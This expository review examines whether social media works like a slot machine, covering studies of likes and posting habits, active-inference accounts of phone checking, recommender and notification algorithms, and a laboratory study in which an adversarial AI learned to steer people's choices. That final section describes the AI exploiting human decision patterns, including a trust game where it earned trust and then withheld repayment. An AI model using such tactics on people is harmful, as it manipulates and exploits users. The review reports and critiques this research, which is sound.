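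Likes and posting could rise together for other reasons. For example, someone on holiday may post more often and also get more likes because her pictures are better. The researchers ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, supposedly from other users. People waited about 11 percent longer between posts when they received fewer likes (p = .013).

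The experiment shows that more likes can make people post sooner, but not that unpredictable likes do. Likes were equally unpredictable in both halves, each of which had ten equally likely numbers of likes. A test of unpredictability would have to keep the average the same, for example by comparing posts that always get ten likes with posts that get anywhere from 0 to 20.

Other studies suggest the effect of likes is small. Psychiatric News' *Individuals With Depression Do Respond to Social Media Likes* reports on three datasets in which people who got more likes per post one day tended to post more the next. The standardised effects were only about 0.01 to 0.02, and many individuals posted less after getting more likes. The association was stronger among people with more symptoms of depression.

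Adolescents may be more sensitive than adults. In *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) fitted the same kind of model to 16,613 Instagram users and found that 13- to 19-year-olds had a learning rate 44 percent higher than people in their thirties. The difference was only 0.08 standard deviations, because learning rates varied widely among people of the same age. If the rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen adult only about 52 percent of the time.

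In an experiment with 194 people, da Silva Pinho and colleagues found that a drop in likes lowered adolescents' mood more than adults', but they found no such difference in its effect on posting speed. Likes can evidently affect people's mood without a matching effect on how often they post.

### When posting has become a habit

Anderson and Wood (2023) argue in *Social Motivations’ Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior* that likes lose much of their influence once people post out of habit. They first reanalysed Lindström and colleagues' Instagram data, leaving out accounts that averaged more than 1,000 likes per post. Likes sped up posting mainly among people who posted infrequently. This evidence was only suggestive, because the measure of habit, how often people posted, overlapped with the outcome, how soon they posted again. The researchers also didn't know whether the likes had arrived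 before the next post.

To solve both problems, Anderson and Wood followed 121 Facebook users for a week. Participants added a blank profile as a friend, and research assistants used it to check their pages about every fifteen minutes from 8 a.m. to 11 p.m. The assistants recorded 1,907 posts and the reactions to them. Participants also rated how automatic posting felt to them and reported how often they had posted over the previous month.

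People with weak posting habits posted again sooner when a post received more positive reactions, but reactions made no significant difference to how soon people with strong habits posted again. The result was similar when habit was measured by past posting frequency, although the effect among infrequent posters just missed statistical significance (p = .067). For comments, the difference between habitual and occasional posters appeared with only one of the two measures of habit.

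Habitual posters were at least as likely as occasional posters to say that good feedback made them post more, and they said feedback mattered to them at least as much. But during the week, changes in how much feedback they received had little effect on their posting. This resembles a well-trained rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer values, except that the posters still valued their reward.

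If familiar cues trigger a habit, changing those cues should interrupt it. Facebook's redesign on 20 April 2007 provided another test of this idea. It made friends' posts more prominent and added a box that invited users to say what they were doing. Anderson and Wood compared the month before with the month after, using 41,199 posts by 5,319 people. They estimated that people who had posted about once a week waited roughly 10 percent less between posts after the change, while people who had posted daily waited about 43 percent longer. The daily posters later returned to their old pace. In an earlier paper, Anderson and Wood (2021) found that another redesign, in 2008, also disrupted posting only among frequent users.

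The estimate for daily posters is uncertain. They had made about 180 posts in six months, while the average person in the data had made 15, so the figure depends on a line fitted mostly to people who posted far less. Everyone also got the new design on the same day, so other events that spring could have contributed, though Anderson and Wood found no similar pattern around a date one month later.

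Both accounts could be right about different stages of use. Rewards may help to build a habit but have less influence once it exists. A new user may post because friends respond, and their likes may bring her back often enough for posting to become linked to the app, the sofa or a free moment after dinner. After that, she may post at her usual pace whether her last picture got three likes or thirty.

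So far, though, the evidence comes mostly from comparing different people. Anderson and Wood could not clearly distinguish new users from long-standing users who seldom post. Frequent posters might always have been less sensitive to likes. To see whether sensitivity declines, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first post onward.

Likes could also affect frequent posters less because of experience rather than habit. A woman who has posted a thousand times knows roughly how many likes to expect, so she learns little from one disappointing post. She might still post less often if her friends ignored her for months. Lindström and colleagues estimated the effect of a running average of likes, while Anderson and Wood mainly studied the reactions to the latest post. When Anderson and Wood combined the reactions to the last five posts, the difference between habitual and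 occasional posters disappeared, but few participants had posted enough for this to be a good test.

### How far a feed resembles a slot machine

Most people on social media spend their time browsing, so studies of posting cover only part of the comparison with slot machines. The dissertation *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use* examines whether scrolling on Twitter also becomes insensitive to reward, and its subtitle attributes both frequent posting and frequent scrolling to habit. The rewards of scrolling are the posts themselves. Each swipe may bring up a good one, and the user can swipe again at once.

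Critics who make the comparison often add that platforms use a variable-ratio schedule. Niazi found no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms do this, and confirming it would require design details that companies have not made public. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that feedback on social media is irregular in a way that could keep people motivated. Niazi's review is selective and has a single author, so it might have missed evidence, but the burden of proof is on those who say platforms use such a schedule.

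A slot machine's designers choose how often it pays, whereas a dull post in a user's feed may be a bad prediction by the recommender. If so, her feed would become less like a slot machine as the software improved. A company could instead hold back good posts on purpose to keep her looking, but an irregular feed is not evidence that it does.

Checking for messages is rewarded on a different schedule from scrolling. Suppose a woman receives messages at random times, one an hour on average. If she checks every five minutes, she will find something new about 8 percent of the time. If she checks once an hour, she will find something about 63 percent of the time. She gets the same number of messages either way, because checking doesn't make them arrive sooner. Checking messages is closer to a variable-interval schedule, on which animals respond steadily but more slowly than on a variable-ratio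 one. Scrolling is more like a ratio schedule, since each swipe brings another post and faster swiping brings the good ones sooner.

Without relying on any particular reward schedule, Manuali identifies four features that are likely to make an activity more addictive: numerical scores, uncertain rewards, a short wait for rewards, and sights or sounds that stand out. He does not claim that any of them is necessary, or that all four together guarantee addiction.

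Manuali tries to separate the features by looking for games that depend mainly on one of them. In "gacha" games, people pay for a chance to win a character or an item, which isolates uncertainty. In the relaxed mode of *Smash Hit*, players break glass obstacles with no score and little uncertainty about what comes next, which isolates quick rewards. These examples are helpful illustrations but weak evidence, because the games differ in many other ways and a game can be popular without being addictive.

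Manuali finds scores and uncertain rewards in posting on social media, since nobody knows how many likes a picture will get. He finds quick rewards and eye-catching features in browsing. He could reasonably have counted uncertainty as a feature of browsing too, because people scrolling through a feed don't know whether the next post will interest them until they reach it.

If uncertainty is a large part of what keeps people responding, they should respond less when rewards become more predictable. Delivering notifications in hourly batches made little difference in the Indian trial, but this was only a partial test because people still did not know what each batch would contain.

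## The predictive-brain account of why people keep looking

Someone waiting for a train may open her inbox without expecting anything good in it. Reward learning can explain this if enough good messages have come in the past. Active inference, a theory from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, offers another explanation, which is that people look partly to find out what is there. According to this theory, the brain predicts its sensations and acts to keep prediction error low over time.

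### Two ways to remove an error

In active inference, the brain has a generative model, which is what it has learned about how the world produces sensations. It uses the model to predict what it will sense next, and any mismatch between the prediction and the sensation is a prediction error. *Digital Being* (White, Clark and Miller, 2024) illustrates this with body temperature. A person expects to be at about 37°C, so a chill produces an error. She can remove the error by getting used to the cold, which changes the prediction, or by fetching a blanket, which changes the sensation.

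Precision is the brain's confidence in a signal, and it determines how much a prediction error changes what a person believes or does. Bruineberg (2023), in *Adversarial inference*, imagines someone in a foggy room. She should trust her ears more than her eyes, so an unexpected sound should change her mind more than an unexpected shape.

The long-term aim is to keep surprisal low, but surprisal here depends on the model. Freezing is improbable under a model that suits a human body, even for someone who saw the cold weather coming. The brain cannot calculate surprisal directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Friston proposes that it reduces a quantity called free energy instead:

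F = S(o) + D

S(o) is the surprisal of an observation o. D measures how far the brain's beliefs about the cause of o are from the beliefs that Bayes' theorem would give. D is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal, and keeping free energy low keeps surprisal low too. Perception reduces D, for example when a person looks again at what seemed to be an apple and realises that it is a frog. This example comes from the main textbook on the theory, which Lundh reviews in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (2026). Action can reduce S(o), as the blanket does.

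### The dark room

If the brain tries to avoid surprises, a dark, empty room should suit it perfectly. Friston, Thornton and Clark discussed this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), and Sun and Firestone revived it in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). Sun and Firestone explain that hunger alone does not answer the objection, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Klein, who says that in such a room he would get hungrier and hungrier and then die, without any surprises.

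One reply is that the body keeps making optimistic predictions. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark suggest that people go on predicting adequate blood sugar even in a famine, so hunger remains a prediction error until they eat. Sun and Firestone respond in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* by imagining a dark room with a drip and a thermostat that meet every bodily need, and they doubt that anyone would stay there.

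A better reply concerns the future. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent who wants few errors in the long run has to learn about the world now, even if this brings more errors for a while. Active inference therefore gives each possible course of action a score, its expected free energy. There are several versions of the formula, and a common one amounts to:

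G = −(expected information gain) − (expected value)

The information gain is the Bayesian surprise the person expects from the action. The value is how well she expects the results to match what she wants. The lower an action's score, the more likely she is to choose it. Sitting in the dark brings no information, because she already knows what she will see. Lundh quotes Friston and his colleagues, who say that the first thing anyone would do in a dark room is turn on the light.

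White and colleagues say that people feel good when their prediction errors fall faster than expected and bad when they fall more slowly. People therefore look for uncertainty that they can clear up. Too little of it is boring and too much is frustrating, which fits how the babies looked away from toys that appeared too predictably or too unpredictably. White and colleagues mention the rise in jigsaw sales during the COVID-19 lockdowns. A social media post takes only seconds, though, compared with hours for a jigsaw. *Social Media Platforms* (2022), an earlier essay, proposes that the platforms' social features all offer a quick and easy way to reduce error.

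### An inbox that fills up again

Bruineberg wants to explain a familiar kind of distraction. While writing, he sometimes finds himself scrolling through Twitter, although he has switched off his notifications and cannot remember deciding to look. Herbert Simon's idea that information uses up attention does not explain this well, because nothing on the screen was competing for Bruineberg's attention. Libraries are full of information too, but nobody forms a habit of checking a particular page of a book, because the page doesn't change.

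An inbox's contents change when nobody is looking, so checking it removes the uncertainty about whether something has come, but the uncertainty soon starts to grow again. Bruineberg distinguishes uncertainty about what something is generally like from uncertainty about what it will do next. A person who throws a die enough times will learn whether it is fair, but she still won't know how the next throw will land. In the same way, a user who knows what her feed is generally like will always be uncertain about the next post.

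Checking is also very easy. Bruineberg can switch from his text to Twitter with a swipe and a few taps, about as much effort as looking up a reference. He cites evidence that people lean toward the easier of two movements even when they are supposed to choose by a rule. If so, a device that makes distraction as easy as work does not help people keep working. He knew of no active inference model that included the effort of moving, so this part of the argument relies on research outside the theory. A phone also makes checking possible on a train, in bed or during a conversation.

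Motives can change as people act on them. Bruineberg describes a person walking to a bakery who wants a pastry more as she gets closer, partly because she is now likely to get one. He speculates that someone who opens Twitter when she feels anxious about her status may similarly infer, from the hours she spends there, that status must matter to her.

In this account, people would check their phones often even if no designer had tried to make the content enticing. Bruineberg calls a device that makes distraction this easy "bad scaffolding" rather than hostile scaffolding, because it need not serve anyone's interests. This weakens part of the case against technology companies. Ordinary email has all the features he describes, and people checked it before any software could predict what would bring them back.

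However, the content has to matter at least a little. Each throw of a fair die resolves about 2.6 bits of uncertainty, but hardly anyone keeps throwing a die just to see how it lands. A message may be from her sister or her employer, so she has a reason to look. The value term in the formula therefore explains some of what Bruineberg attributes to uncertainty.

### How soon to check again

A calculation shows how quickly an inbox becomes worth checking. Suppose a woman has just read all her messages, and new ones arrive at random, two an hour on average. After t minutes, the probability that at least one is waiting is p = 1 − exp(−t/30). Her uncertainty is the average surprisal of the two possible answers:

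H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Time since last check | Chance that a message is waiting | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.6% | 0.05 bits |
| 1 minute | 3% | 0.2 bits |
| 5 minutes | 15% | 0.6 bits |
| 21 minutes | 50% | 1 bit |
| 1 hour | 86% | 0.6 bits |

Her uncertainty about whether a message has come peaks at 1 bit after about 21 minutes, when the chance is 50%. It then falls because she becomes fairly sure that one has come, though she may wonder more and more what it is.

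If checking takes any effort, the account predicts that people will leave some time between checks, because someone who emptied her inbox ten seconds ago has almost nothing to find out. Bruineberg disagrees, saying that he might go straight back to his inbox after checking it because nobody can remove the uncertainty for good. He also quotes a heavy smartphone user who, when bored, taps the same news article over and over in the hope of a new story. But uncertainty takes time to return, so an immediate second check must have another cause.

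Habit is a plausible explanation for why people keep checking their phones after finding nothing. If boredom or the phone in their hand prompts them to check, that cue is still there after the first check. Compulsion is another plausible explanation. In surveys of young people in the United States and Indonesia, *When Digital Connectivity Drivers Meet Digital Disconnection* measured habitual checking, which people do without awareness, separately from compulsive checking, which feels urgent and hard to control. The two were related but distinct, with correlations of about 0.67.

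The best interval between checks depends on how much effort each check takes. If checking took no effort, she would learn most by checking constantly. Checking every minute would resolve about 12 bits an hour, while checking every 21 minutes would resolve only about 3. If the effort of each check were worth 0.3 bits to her, she would do best to check every five or six minutes. If a better phone reduced that effort to 0.05 bits, the best interval would shrink to about one minute. The conversion between effort and bits is invented, but the direction of the change supports Bruineberg's emphasis on ease.

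### When the platform predicts the user

Unlike an inbox, the software that arranges a feed may try to predict its user. Bruineberg calls it adversarial inference when the user and the software predict each other and have opposed goals. The user predicts what she will see and acts on her predictions by scrolling, tapping or leaving. The software uses her actions as data to predict what will keep her there, and what it shows her next becomes her data. Its prediction has succeeded if she stays, and it can change the feed if she starts to leave.

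Mutual prediction can be cooperative. The textbook that Lundh reviews describes two birds with similar models of a song. Each sings only when it does not hear the part it predicts, so they take turns. Bruineberg notes that most simulations of two such agents are cooperative in this way because researchers give both the same model. A feed becomes adversarial when the software's goal is to lengthen a visit that the user would rather end.

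Bruineberg thinks conflict between the user's goals and the platform's is part of the business model. The goals surely overlap some of the time, since a user who opens the app for news of her sister may stay longer because she finds it. They conflict once she has seen the news and wants to go to bed. He also mentions a worrying possible side effect. If people in a bad mood use social media for longer, software optimized only for longer use could learn to lower their mood, even if nobody intended that.

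The comparison between a brain and a feed is loose. Software can learn to keep people scrolling by measuring how long they watched similar videos, without a model of the whole person. The idea of adversarial inference can hold even if active inference is wrong about the human brain, as long as a person's behaviour is partly predictable and a company gains by predicting it.

### A distorted picture of the world

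White and colleagues focus more on what people see on social media and how it affects them. Like Bruineberg, they think feeds provide more novelty than people could find elsewhere. A user can exchange messages with strangers anywhere, and when she is bored, she can swipe to see something new. They compare this to internet pornography, which offers more sexual novelty in one evening than a person's ancestors would have encountered in a lifetime.

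Notifications add suspense, because a user learns that something has happened before she learns what. Active inference can explain why this might work so well. Before the buzz, the woman with the inbox has at most 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a message is waiting. Afterwards she knows that one is, but if eight friends are equally likely to have sent it, she has 3 bits of uncertainty about the sender, which she can remove with a tap. This would help explain why the Londoners who wore cameras nearly always picked up the phone when they noticed a notification.

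The direct evidence for the effect of suspense is weaker than White and colleagues suggest. They cite a popular book for the claim that pressing a button to reveal information leads to compulsive behaviour. They also report that 65 to 89 percent of smartphone users have felt their phone vibrate when it had not, but the studies they cite were of medical staff and undergraduates. The theory can still explain a false vibration as a confident prediction that outweighs a weak signal from the skin.

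The account's most distinctive claim is that social media can distort a person's generative model. A user won't believe an old school friend who posts that he has grown wings, but she may believe his pictures of a life of luxury, because they look realistic and such lives exist. After seeing thousands of retouched faces and expensive breakfasts, she may come to expect people to look and live like this. Her own life then produces prediction errors that she cannot easily remove. Knowing that the pictures are misleading may not protect her, since studies have found that labels on altered images do not make viewers feel any better.

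White and colleagues describe two ways this can go badly. First, she may change her body to match the pictures. In one survey of young people online, 48 percent said they had felt influenced or pressured by social media to consider cosmetic surgery. Second, she may keep failing to meet her expectations without lowering them, until she comes to expect failure. White and colleagues compare this to accounts of depression in which people stop adjusting their expectations to what happens.

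Players of *World of Warcraft* may spend years as elves or orcs, but they don't usually want surgery to look like them. White and colleagues think this is because the game has its own rules and looks unlike ordinary life, so players don't carry its expectations outside it. Comparing these players with people who follow influencers suggests that realism matters more than time spent. The comparison would be more convincing if the same people had spent similar amounts of time on both, since those who choose fantasy games may differ from those who follow influencers.

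White and colleagues concede that the evidence of harm is mixed. They cite reviews that found very small links between social media and poor well-being, and that found much of the research to be of poor quality. They say they aim to show how such effects could arise, without assuming that they exist. Later in the paper, however, they write that existing platforms cause falls in well-being, which their explanation of how this could happen does not show.

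The two papers explain different things, and their accounts can conflict in particular cases. Someone who checks a plain email account forty times a day, and never sees a retouched face, is a central case for Bruineberg, but White and colleagues have less to say about her. Someone who looks at influencers for an hour every Sunday and feels worse all week fits White and colleagues' account but not Bruineberg's. The papers also point to different remedies. If Bruineberg is right, making a phone harder to reach should help even if the content stays the same. White and colleagues consider limiting the filters people use to improve their pictures, but prefer to teach people how online life can mislead them.

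### Could the account be wrong?

Bruineberg calls his analysis a thinking tool, not a model of how people use phones. Current models work for simple tasks, such as finding a way through a maze. To model someone using a phone, a researcher would have to specify which of countless actions that person considers and which of their many desires matters at that moment.

Critics think this freedom to fill in the details is the theory's main weakness. If a woman checks her phone every minute, a supporter can say she is very uncertain. If she leaves it in a drawer all weekend, he can say she predicted a quiet weekend and acted to make it come true. Sun and Firestone compare this to Skinner's idea that people who talk to themselves must find it rewarding, which the linguist Noam Chomsky dismissed as explaining nothing. They add that supporters do not say how far ahead people look when they try to reduce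 errors, whether a day or a lifetime. Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, objects that researchers often infer people's prior beliefs from the behaviour those beliefs are supposed to explain.

Another of Sun and Firestone's objections applies well to phones. In active inference, a person's prediction that she will eat helps make her eat. Sun and Firestone point out that someone who predicts she will drink too much on a night out may ask her friends to stop her. A woman who expects to waste the evening on her phone may likewise give it to her flatmate. If predictions were generally self-fulfilling, expecting to scroll should make her scroll. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that people also learn when to act on a prediction and when to revise it, but this adds another adjustable part to the theory.

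Supporters reply that critics are objecting to the wrong thing. Seth and colleagues accept that the free energy principle is a framework, not a testable hypothesis, but they think that particular models based on it can be tested. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) similarly distinguishes the principle, which is mathematics, from active inference, which makes claims about how organisms work. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, defend the framework as a source of hypotheses about the brain's anatomy and physiology, though such hypotheses are far from predicting when someone will look at her phone.

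Van de Cruys and colleagues say that a researcher can make definite predictions after specifying the organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations. In the inbox example, the researcher would measure how often messages arrive, how often the woman thinks they arrive and how much a check bothers her. The researcher would then use these measurements to predict when she will check, before looking at the records.

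Trials that turned off notifications provide a rough test of this account. With notifications off, a person can no longer infer from silence that nothing has come, so she should start more checks herself. The total number of checks did not clearly change in the Indian trial or in *Beyond the Buzz*, but a rise in self-started checks could have been offset by the loss of those that notifications used to prompt. Researchers would have to count self-started checks separately to find out.

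*Predictive coding in psychopathology* argues that predictive theories of mental illness become less convincing if reward learning explains the same data more simply. The same standard is reasonable for the predictive-brain account of why people keep looking. Someone who checks her inbox only for the reward of finding a message would also wait between checks, because an inbox she has just emptied seldom has a new one.

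Explanations based on uncertainty and reward predict different behavior after a long wait. Suppose every message that could arrive has the same content. After two hours, the woman can be 98 percent sure that one is waiting, so her uncertainty has fallen to 0.13 bits. She should be less eager to look than she was after 21 minutes if she checks to resolve uncertainty, but more eager if she checks for the reward. Active inference includes both value and information, so it could explain either result unless researchers decided in advance how much each should count.

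Alavinikoo, Hutcheson and Elhai (2025) provide indirect evidence on this account in *Intolerance of Uncertainty Mediates the Relationship Between Social Anxiety and Problematic Smartphone Use*, a survey of 329 American students. Students with more social anxiety tended to report more problematic phone use, and a dislike of uncertainty statistically accounted for much of the link. One would expect this if people use their phones to relieve uncertainty. But the students answered all the questions at one time, so heavy phone use could also have made them less tolerant of uncertainty. The survey also did not record whether they checked their phones when they were most uncertain.

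In the 2025 picture maze, a model based on novelty predicted people's choices better than one based on information, which seems to count against active inference. A supporter could answer that each click still resolved uncertainty about which picture would come next, as each throw of a die does. The answer is reasonable, but it means that whether the result counts against active inference depends heavily on which uncertainties a researcher chooses to include.

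### Habit without prediction

Other philosophers explain the same behaviour without assuming that the brain estimates uncertainty. In the enactive account, which González de la Torre and colleagues apply to digital platforms, a habit is a self-sustaining pattern of activity that depends on the brain, the body and the surroundings together. For example, a man who opens TikTok whenever he faces a blank document becomes more likely to do so again each time, even if he doesn't expect to learn anything there.

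This makes immediate re-checking easy to understand, since the pattern can start again as soon as it ends. The account also gives a criterion for bad habits. González de la Torre and colleagues regard a person as a network of habits that have to fit together. Scrolling becomes a bad habit when it threatens the rest of the network, for example by crowding out the man's writing, his sleep and his dinners with friends. A person could be very good at resolving uncertainty about his messages and still have a bad habit. However, the account gives no numbers, so it cannot predict how often he will open TikTok, and it does not specify how much writing he has to lose before the habit counts as bad.

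The two approaches are partly compatible. Fingerhut's *Enacting Media* (2021) combines them, treating habits as carrying unspoken expectations about what will happen next. Van de Cruys and colleagues also allow that repeating an action can make the brain more confident in it. But if that is why someone looks at her inbox twice in ten seconds, repetition rather than uncertainty explains the second look.

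A change in how often messages arrive could help to separate checking caused by uncertainty from checking caused by habit. Suppose that most of a woman's messages come from one friend, who goes away for a month without her phone. Once the woman knows this, she is much less uncertain about her inbox, so checks that depend on uncertainty should become rarer at once. Her habitual checks should continue for as long as she meets the same cues.

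## Recommenders and notification systems that learn from behaviour

A company can record what a user does in its app, use software to work out which posts and messages she responds to, and send her more of those, without knowing whether habit or uncertainty brings her back. Critics often say that such software learns what works on people, that it changes what they want, and that its designers intended both. These are separate claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

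### How a feed learns from its users

A recommender system records which posts a user opened, watched or skipped, and uses these records to predict how she will respond to each post it could show her next. It ranks the posts by these predictions, shows her the top ones and uses her responses to make its next predictions.

What a recommender shows people depends heavily on which responses the company chooses to predict. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten, including replying, retweeting, watching a video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*). TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

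A simple ranker can combine several predictions into one score for each post by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding the results. Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10. A woman has a 20 percent chance of liking a friend's beach photographs and a 1 percent chance of replying to them, so the photographs score 0.2 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.3. She has a 5 percent chance of liking a post that insults a politician she admires and a 6 percent chance of replying to it, so the insult scores 0.65 and ranks above the photographs. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding to show her insults, if someone gave replies a high weight, perhaps because they seemed to be a sign of good conversation.

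The records contain responses only to posts that the system has shown. If the woman ignored two gardening videos last year, the system may never show her a third, and so fail to detect that she has since bought a house with a garden.

### Why a feed includes unfamiliar posts

Engineers deal with this gap through exploration, which means sometimes showing an item whose appeal is uncertain instead of one the user would probably like. They usually do this to collect information. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adds another reason: people get tired of a feed that keeps serving their known interests. The Google paper describes experiments on a platform with billions of users, where the software picks hundreds of candidates for each user from 10 million popular items and a separate system ranks them.

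Chen and colleagues tried two main ways of adding unfamiliar material. The simpler one made the software's choices more random. The other changed the reward used to train the software. Normally, the software receives a reward when a user responds well to an item. The researchers multiplied this reward by four if the item also came from a topic the user had not touched in the past week. Unfamiliar items that the user ignored still earned no reward.

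They call such items surprising, but "novel" would be more accurate, since the software only checks whether the user has seen the topic recently. Confusingly, they use "novelty" to mean how few people across the platform have consumed an item.

| | Original system | More random choices | Extra credit for new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding items that users went on to consume | 0.070 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
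| Pairs of recommended items on different topics | 78% | 86% | 86% |
| Recommended items that were on a new topic and got a good response | 3.7% | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| Change in users' overall enjoyment in live tests | – | no significant gain | significant gain |

The first three rows come from recorded data, and the last comes from experiments on users of the platform. More random choices gave people a more varied feed, but they did not enjoy it significantly more, and the version with the most randomness in the live test did slightly worse than the original. Giving the software extra credit for new topics made the feed equally varied and increased enjoyment, even though the recommendations were less accurate. Evidently the new material had to suit the person as well as add variety. Giving the software credit for unfamiliar creators made no difference to enjoyment.

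Users who got the extra new topics also came back on more days. Over six weeks they tried more topics than the control group, and the difference kept growing. In another experiment, the researchers marked the surprising items in each user's history to help the software use them better. More of the "casual" users, who had been active on one to four days in a fortnight, then joined the platform's most active group.

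This is some of the best field evidence that surprising content can bring people back as well as lengthen their visits. It does not show that they came back out of habit, because the feed may also have become more rewarding. Chen and colleagues do not explain how the platform measures enjoyment. If it calculates enjoyment from use, the experiments show only that people used the platform more.

However, Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023), also at Google, write that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show no change in engagement or even a fall. They measure the benefit by the growth of the pool of content that the system can recommend. A new video has no record of responses, so the system has to show it to some users before it can learn who likes it. It can then recommend the video to users in the control group too, so a comparison between the two groups does not show the gain.

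Users also differ in how much novelty they want, and the same user wants more of it on some days than on others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose a system that estimates both a person's lasting taste for unfamiliar content and their appetite for it in the current session. Someone using a music app may want a familiar album at work but something new on a long drive. Software that could tell these occasions apart would be more helpful to listeners and better at keeping them listening. The company could not easily tell from listening time whether it had helped them or just kept them listening.

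### A reminder that wears off

Notifications pose the same problem on a smaller scale, since a company has to choose one message from a limited stock. It can use a bandit algorithm, which tries several messages, measures the response to each and shifts towards those that work best. The name refers to slot machines, because a gambler faced with many of them would try a lot at first, then put most of her tokens into the ones that paid out.

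Yancey and Settles's *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* describes an algorithm that learns from users' behaviour which daily practice reminder to send on Duolingo, the language-learning app. Duolingo says in a blog post that it used to pick each reminder at random from a pool. To see whether it could do better, it analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days, counting a completed lesson as a success.

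For each learner, the algorithm first excludes reminders that don't apply to her, such as one about a bet on her streak (consecutive days of practice) if she hasn't made a bet. It scores the rest by how often people completed a lesson after getting them, then lowers the scores of those she has seen recently. It usually chooses a reminder with a high score, but sometimes chooses a lower-scoring one to keep learning about the others. It adds her response to the data it uses for later choices.

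To score a reminder fairly, Duolingo compares it only with others that it sent to the same type of learner. Someone who has practised for 300 days in a row will probably practise today whatever Duolingo sends her, so a reminder written for people with long streaks would otherwise seem effective even if it did nothing.

The data also confirmed that a reminder works especially well when the learner has never seen it before, and that this advantage wears off. An ordinary bandit algorithm would find the best reminder and send it again and again until nobody noticed it. Duolingo's version subtracts a penalty that is largest just after a learner has seen the reminder, then fades along the same forgetting curve that the company uses for vocabulary. A simple formula for this is:

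score today = usual score − penalty × 0.5^(d/h)

Here d is the number of days since she last saw the reminder, and h is the number of days it takes for the penalty to halve. Suppose reminder A usually scores 20 and reminder B scores 10, the penalty is 15 and h is 7 days. The day after she sees A, its score is 20 − 13.6 = 6.4, so B is ahead. If she does not see B in the meantime, A takes the lead again on the fifth day. (These numbers are invented.)

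Duolingo reports that within weeks more learners were completing lessons more often, and that the method was especially good at bringing back new learners, with tens of thousands returning. The gain is modest for a company that sends millions of reminders a day, but the baseline was strong because every reminder in the pool had already done well in a trial. The result concerns only the choice between reminders, so unlike the HeartSteps trial, it does not show how many people would have acted without one.

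In *Is now a good time?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues describe a system at Twitter that learns when to notify each user. Too many notifications may lead people to turn them off, so the system has to balance prompting a visit today against the chance of reaching the same person next month. In an experiment there, the system kept more users on the platform.

Someone who installed Duolingo to learn Spanish may be grateful for a system that finds the reminder she will act on. But a company could use the same algorithm to keep her in a feed for ten more minutes, so whether it serves or exploits her depends on what the company designs it to maximise.

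### Steering people in the laboratory

A company that tests its messages on users learns what works on average, or on people of a certain type. A stronger claim is that software can work out how one person makes choices and use this to steer her. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan tested this in three experiments, reported in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). Their set-up is a simple version of what Bruineberg calls adversarial inference.

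The researchers first trained a neural network on records of people playing a game normally, until it could predict their next choices. They then trained another program, the adversary, to push this simulated player towards a target. They used a simulated player because training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many games. After this training, they used the adversary on real people recruited online.

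In the choice game, people repeatedly picked the left or the right square and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary had to make them prefer one side, the target. Before each choice it set whether each square would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the whole game. Someone who noticed that both sides had the same number of rewards would have had no reason to favour either.

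The 157 participants chose the target side 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent that equal rewards would suggest. In simulations, the adversary placed rewards on the target side when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other side's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that side. Once a player had settled on the target side, the adversary rewarded that side only occasionally, which kept the player there and saved rewards for later. If the player switched sides, it briefly rewarded the target side more often to bring them back. Nobody had programmed these tactics, including intermittent reinforcement, which Skinner had discovered when he ran short of pellets.

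The adversary trained on human choices got the simulated human player to choose the target 76 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for one trained on a standard mathematical model of reward learning. This is good evidence that software can learn exploitable patterns in human behaviour that a textbook model leaves out.

The second game tested self-control. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90 percent, and hold back for the rare kind. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about how the person was doing, so it used only what it had learned from the simulated player. It spread the rare shapes through the task but put more of them towards the end, when people tended to make more mistakes. The 139 people who faced its sequence made 11.7 errors on average, while people who saw the shapes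 in random order made 9.5. That is 23 percent more errors, but the error rate rose only from 2.7 to 3.3 percent.

The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. When its goal was to earn as much as possible, the adversary began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 investors than a partner that repaid at random.

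Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version to make both sides' total earnings as equal as possible. If someone invested 10 units, which became 30, this version typically returned about a third of that, leaving each side with about 20. Over the game, the gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with random repayments. The same method could therefore train a system to exploit people or to treat them fairly, depending on the target the researchers set.

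These games differ greatly from daily life. Participants earned 40 cents plus, in two of the games, a cent for each reward or unit of money, so they had little reason to think hard. The adversary controlled every reward in the game, whereas someone using a phone can put it down and do something else. The games were also short, and nobody checked whether people would have caught on after a week or come back to play again.

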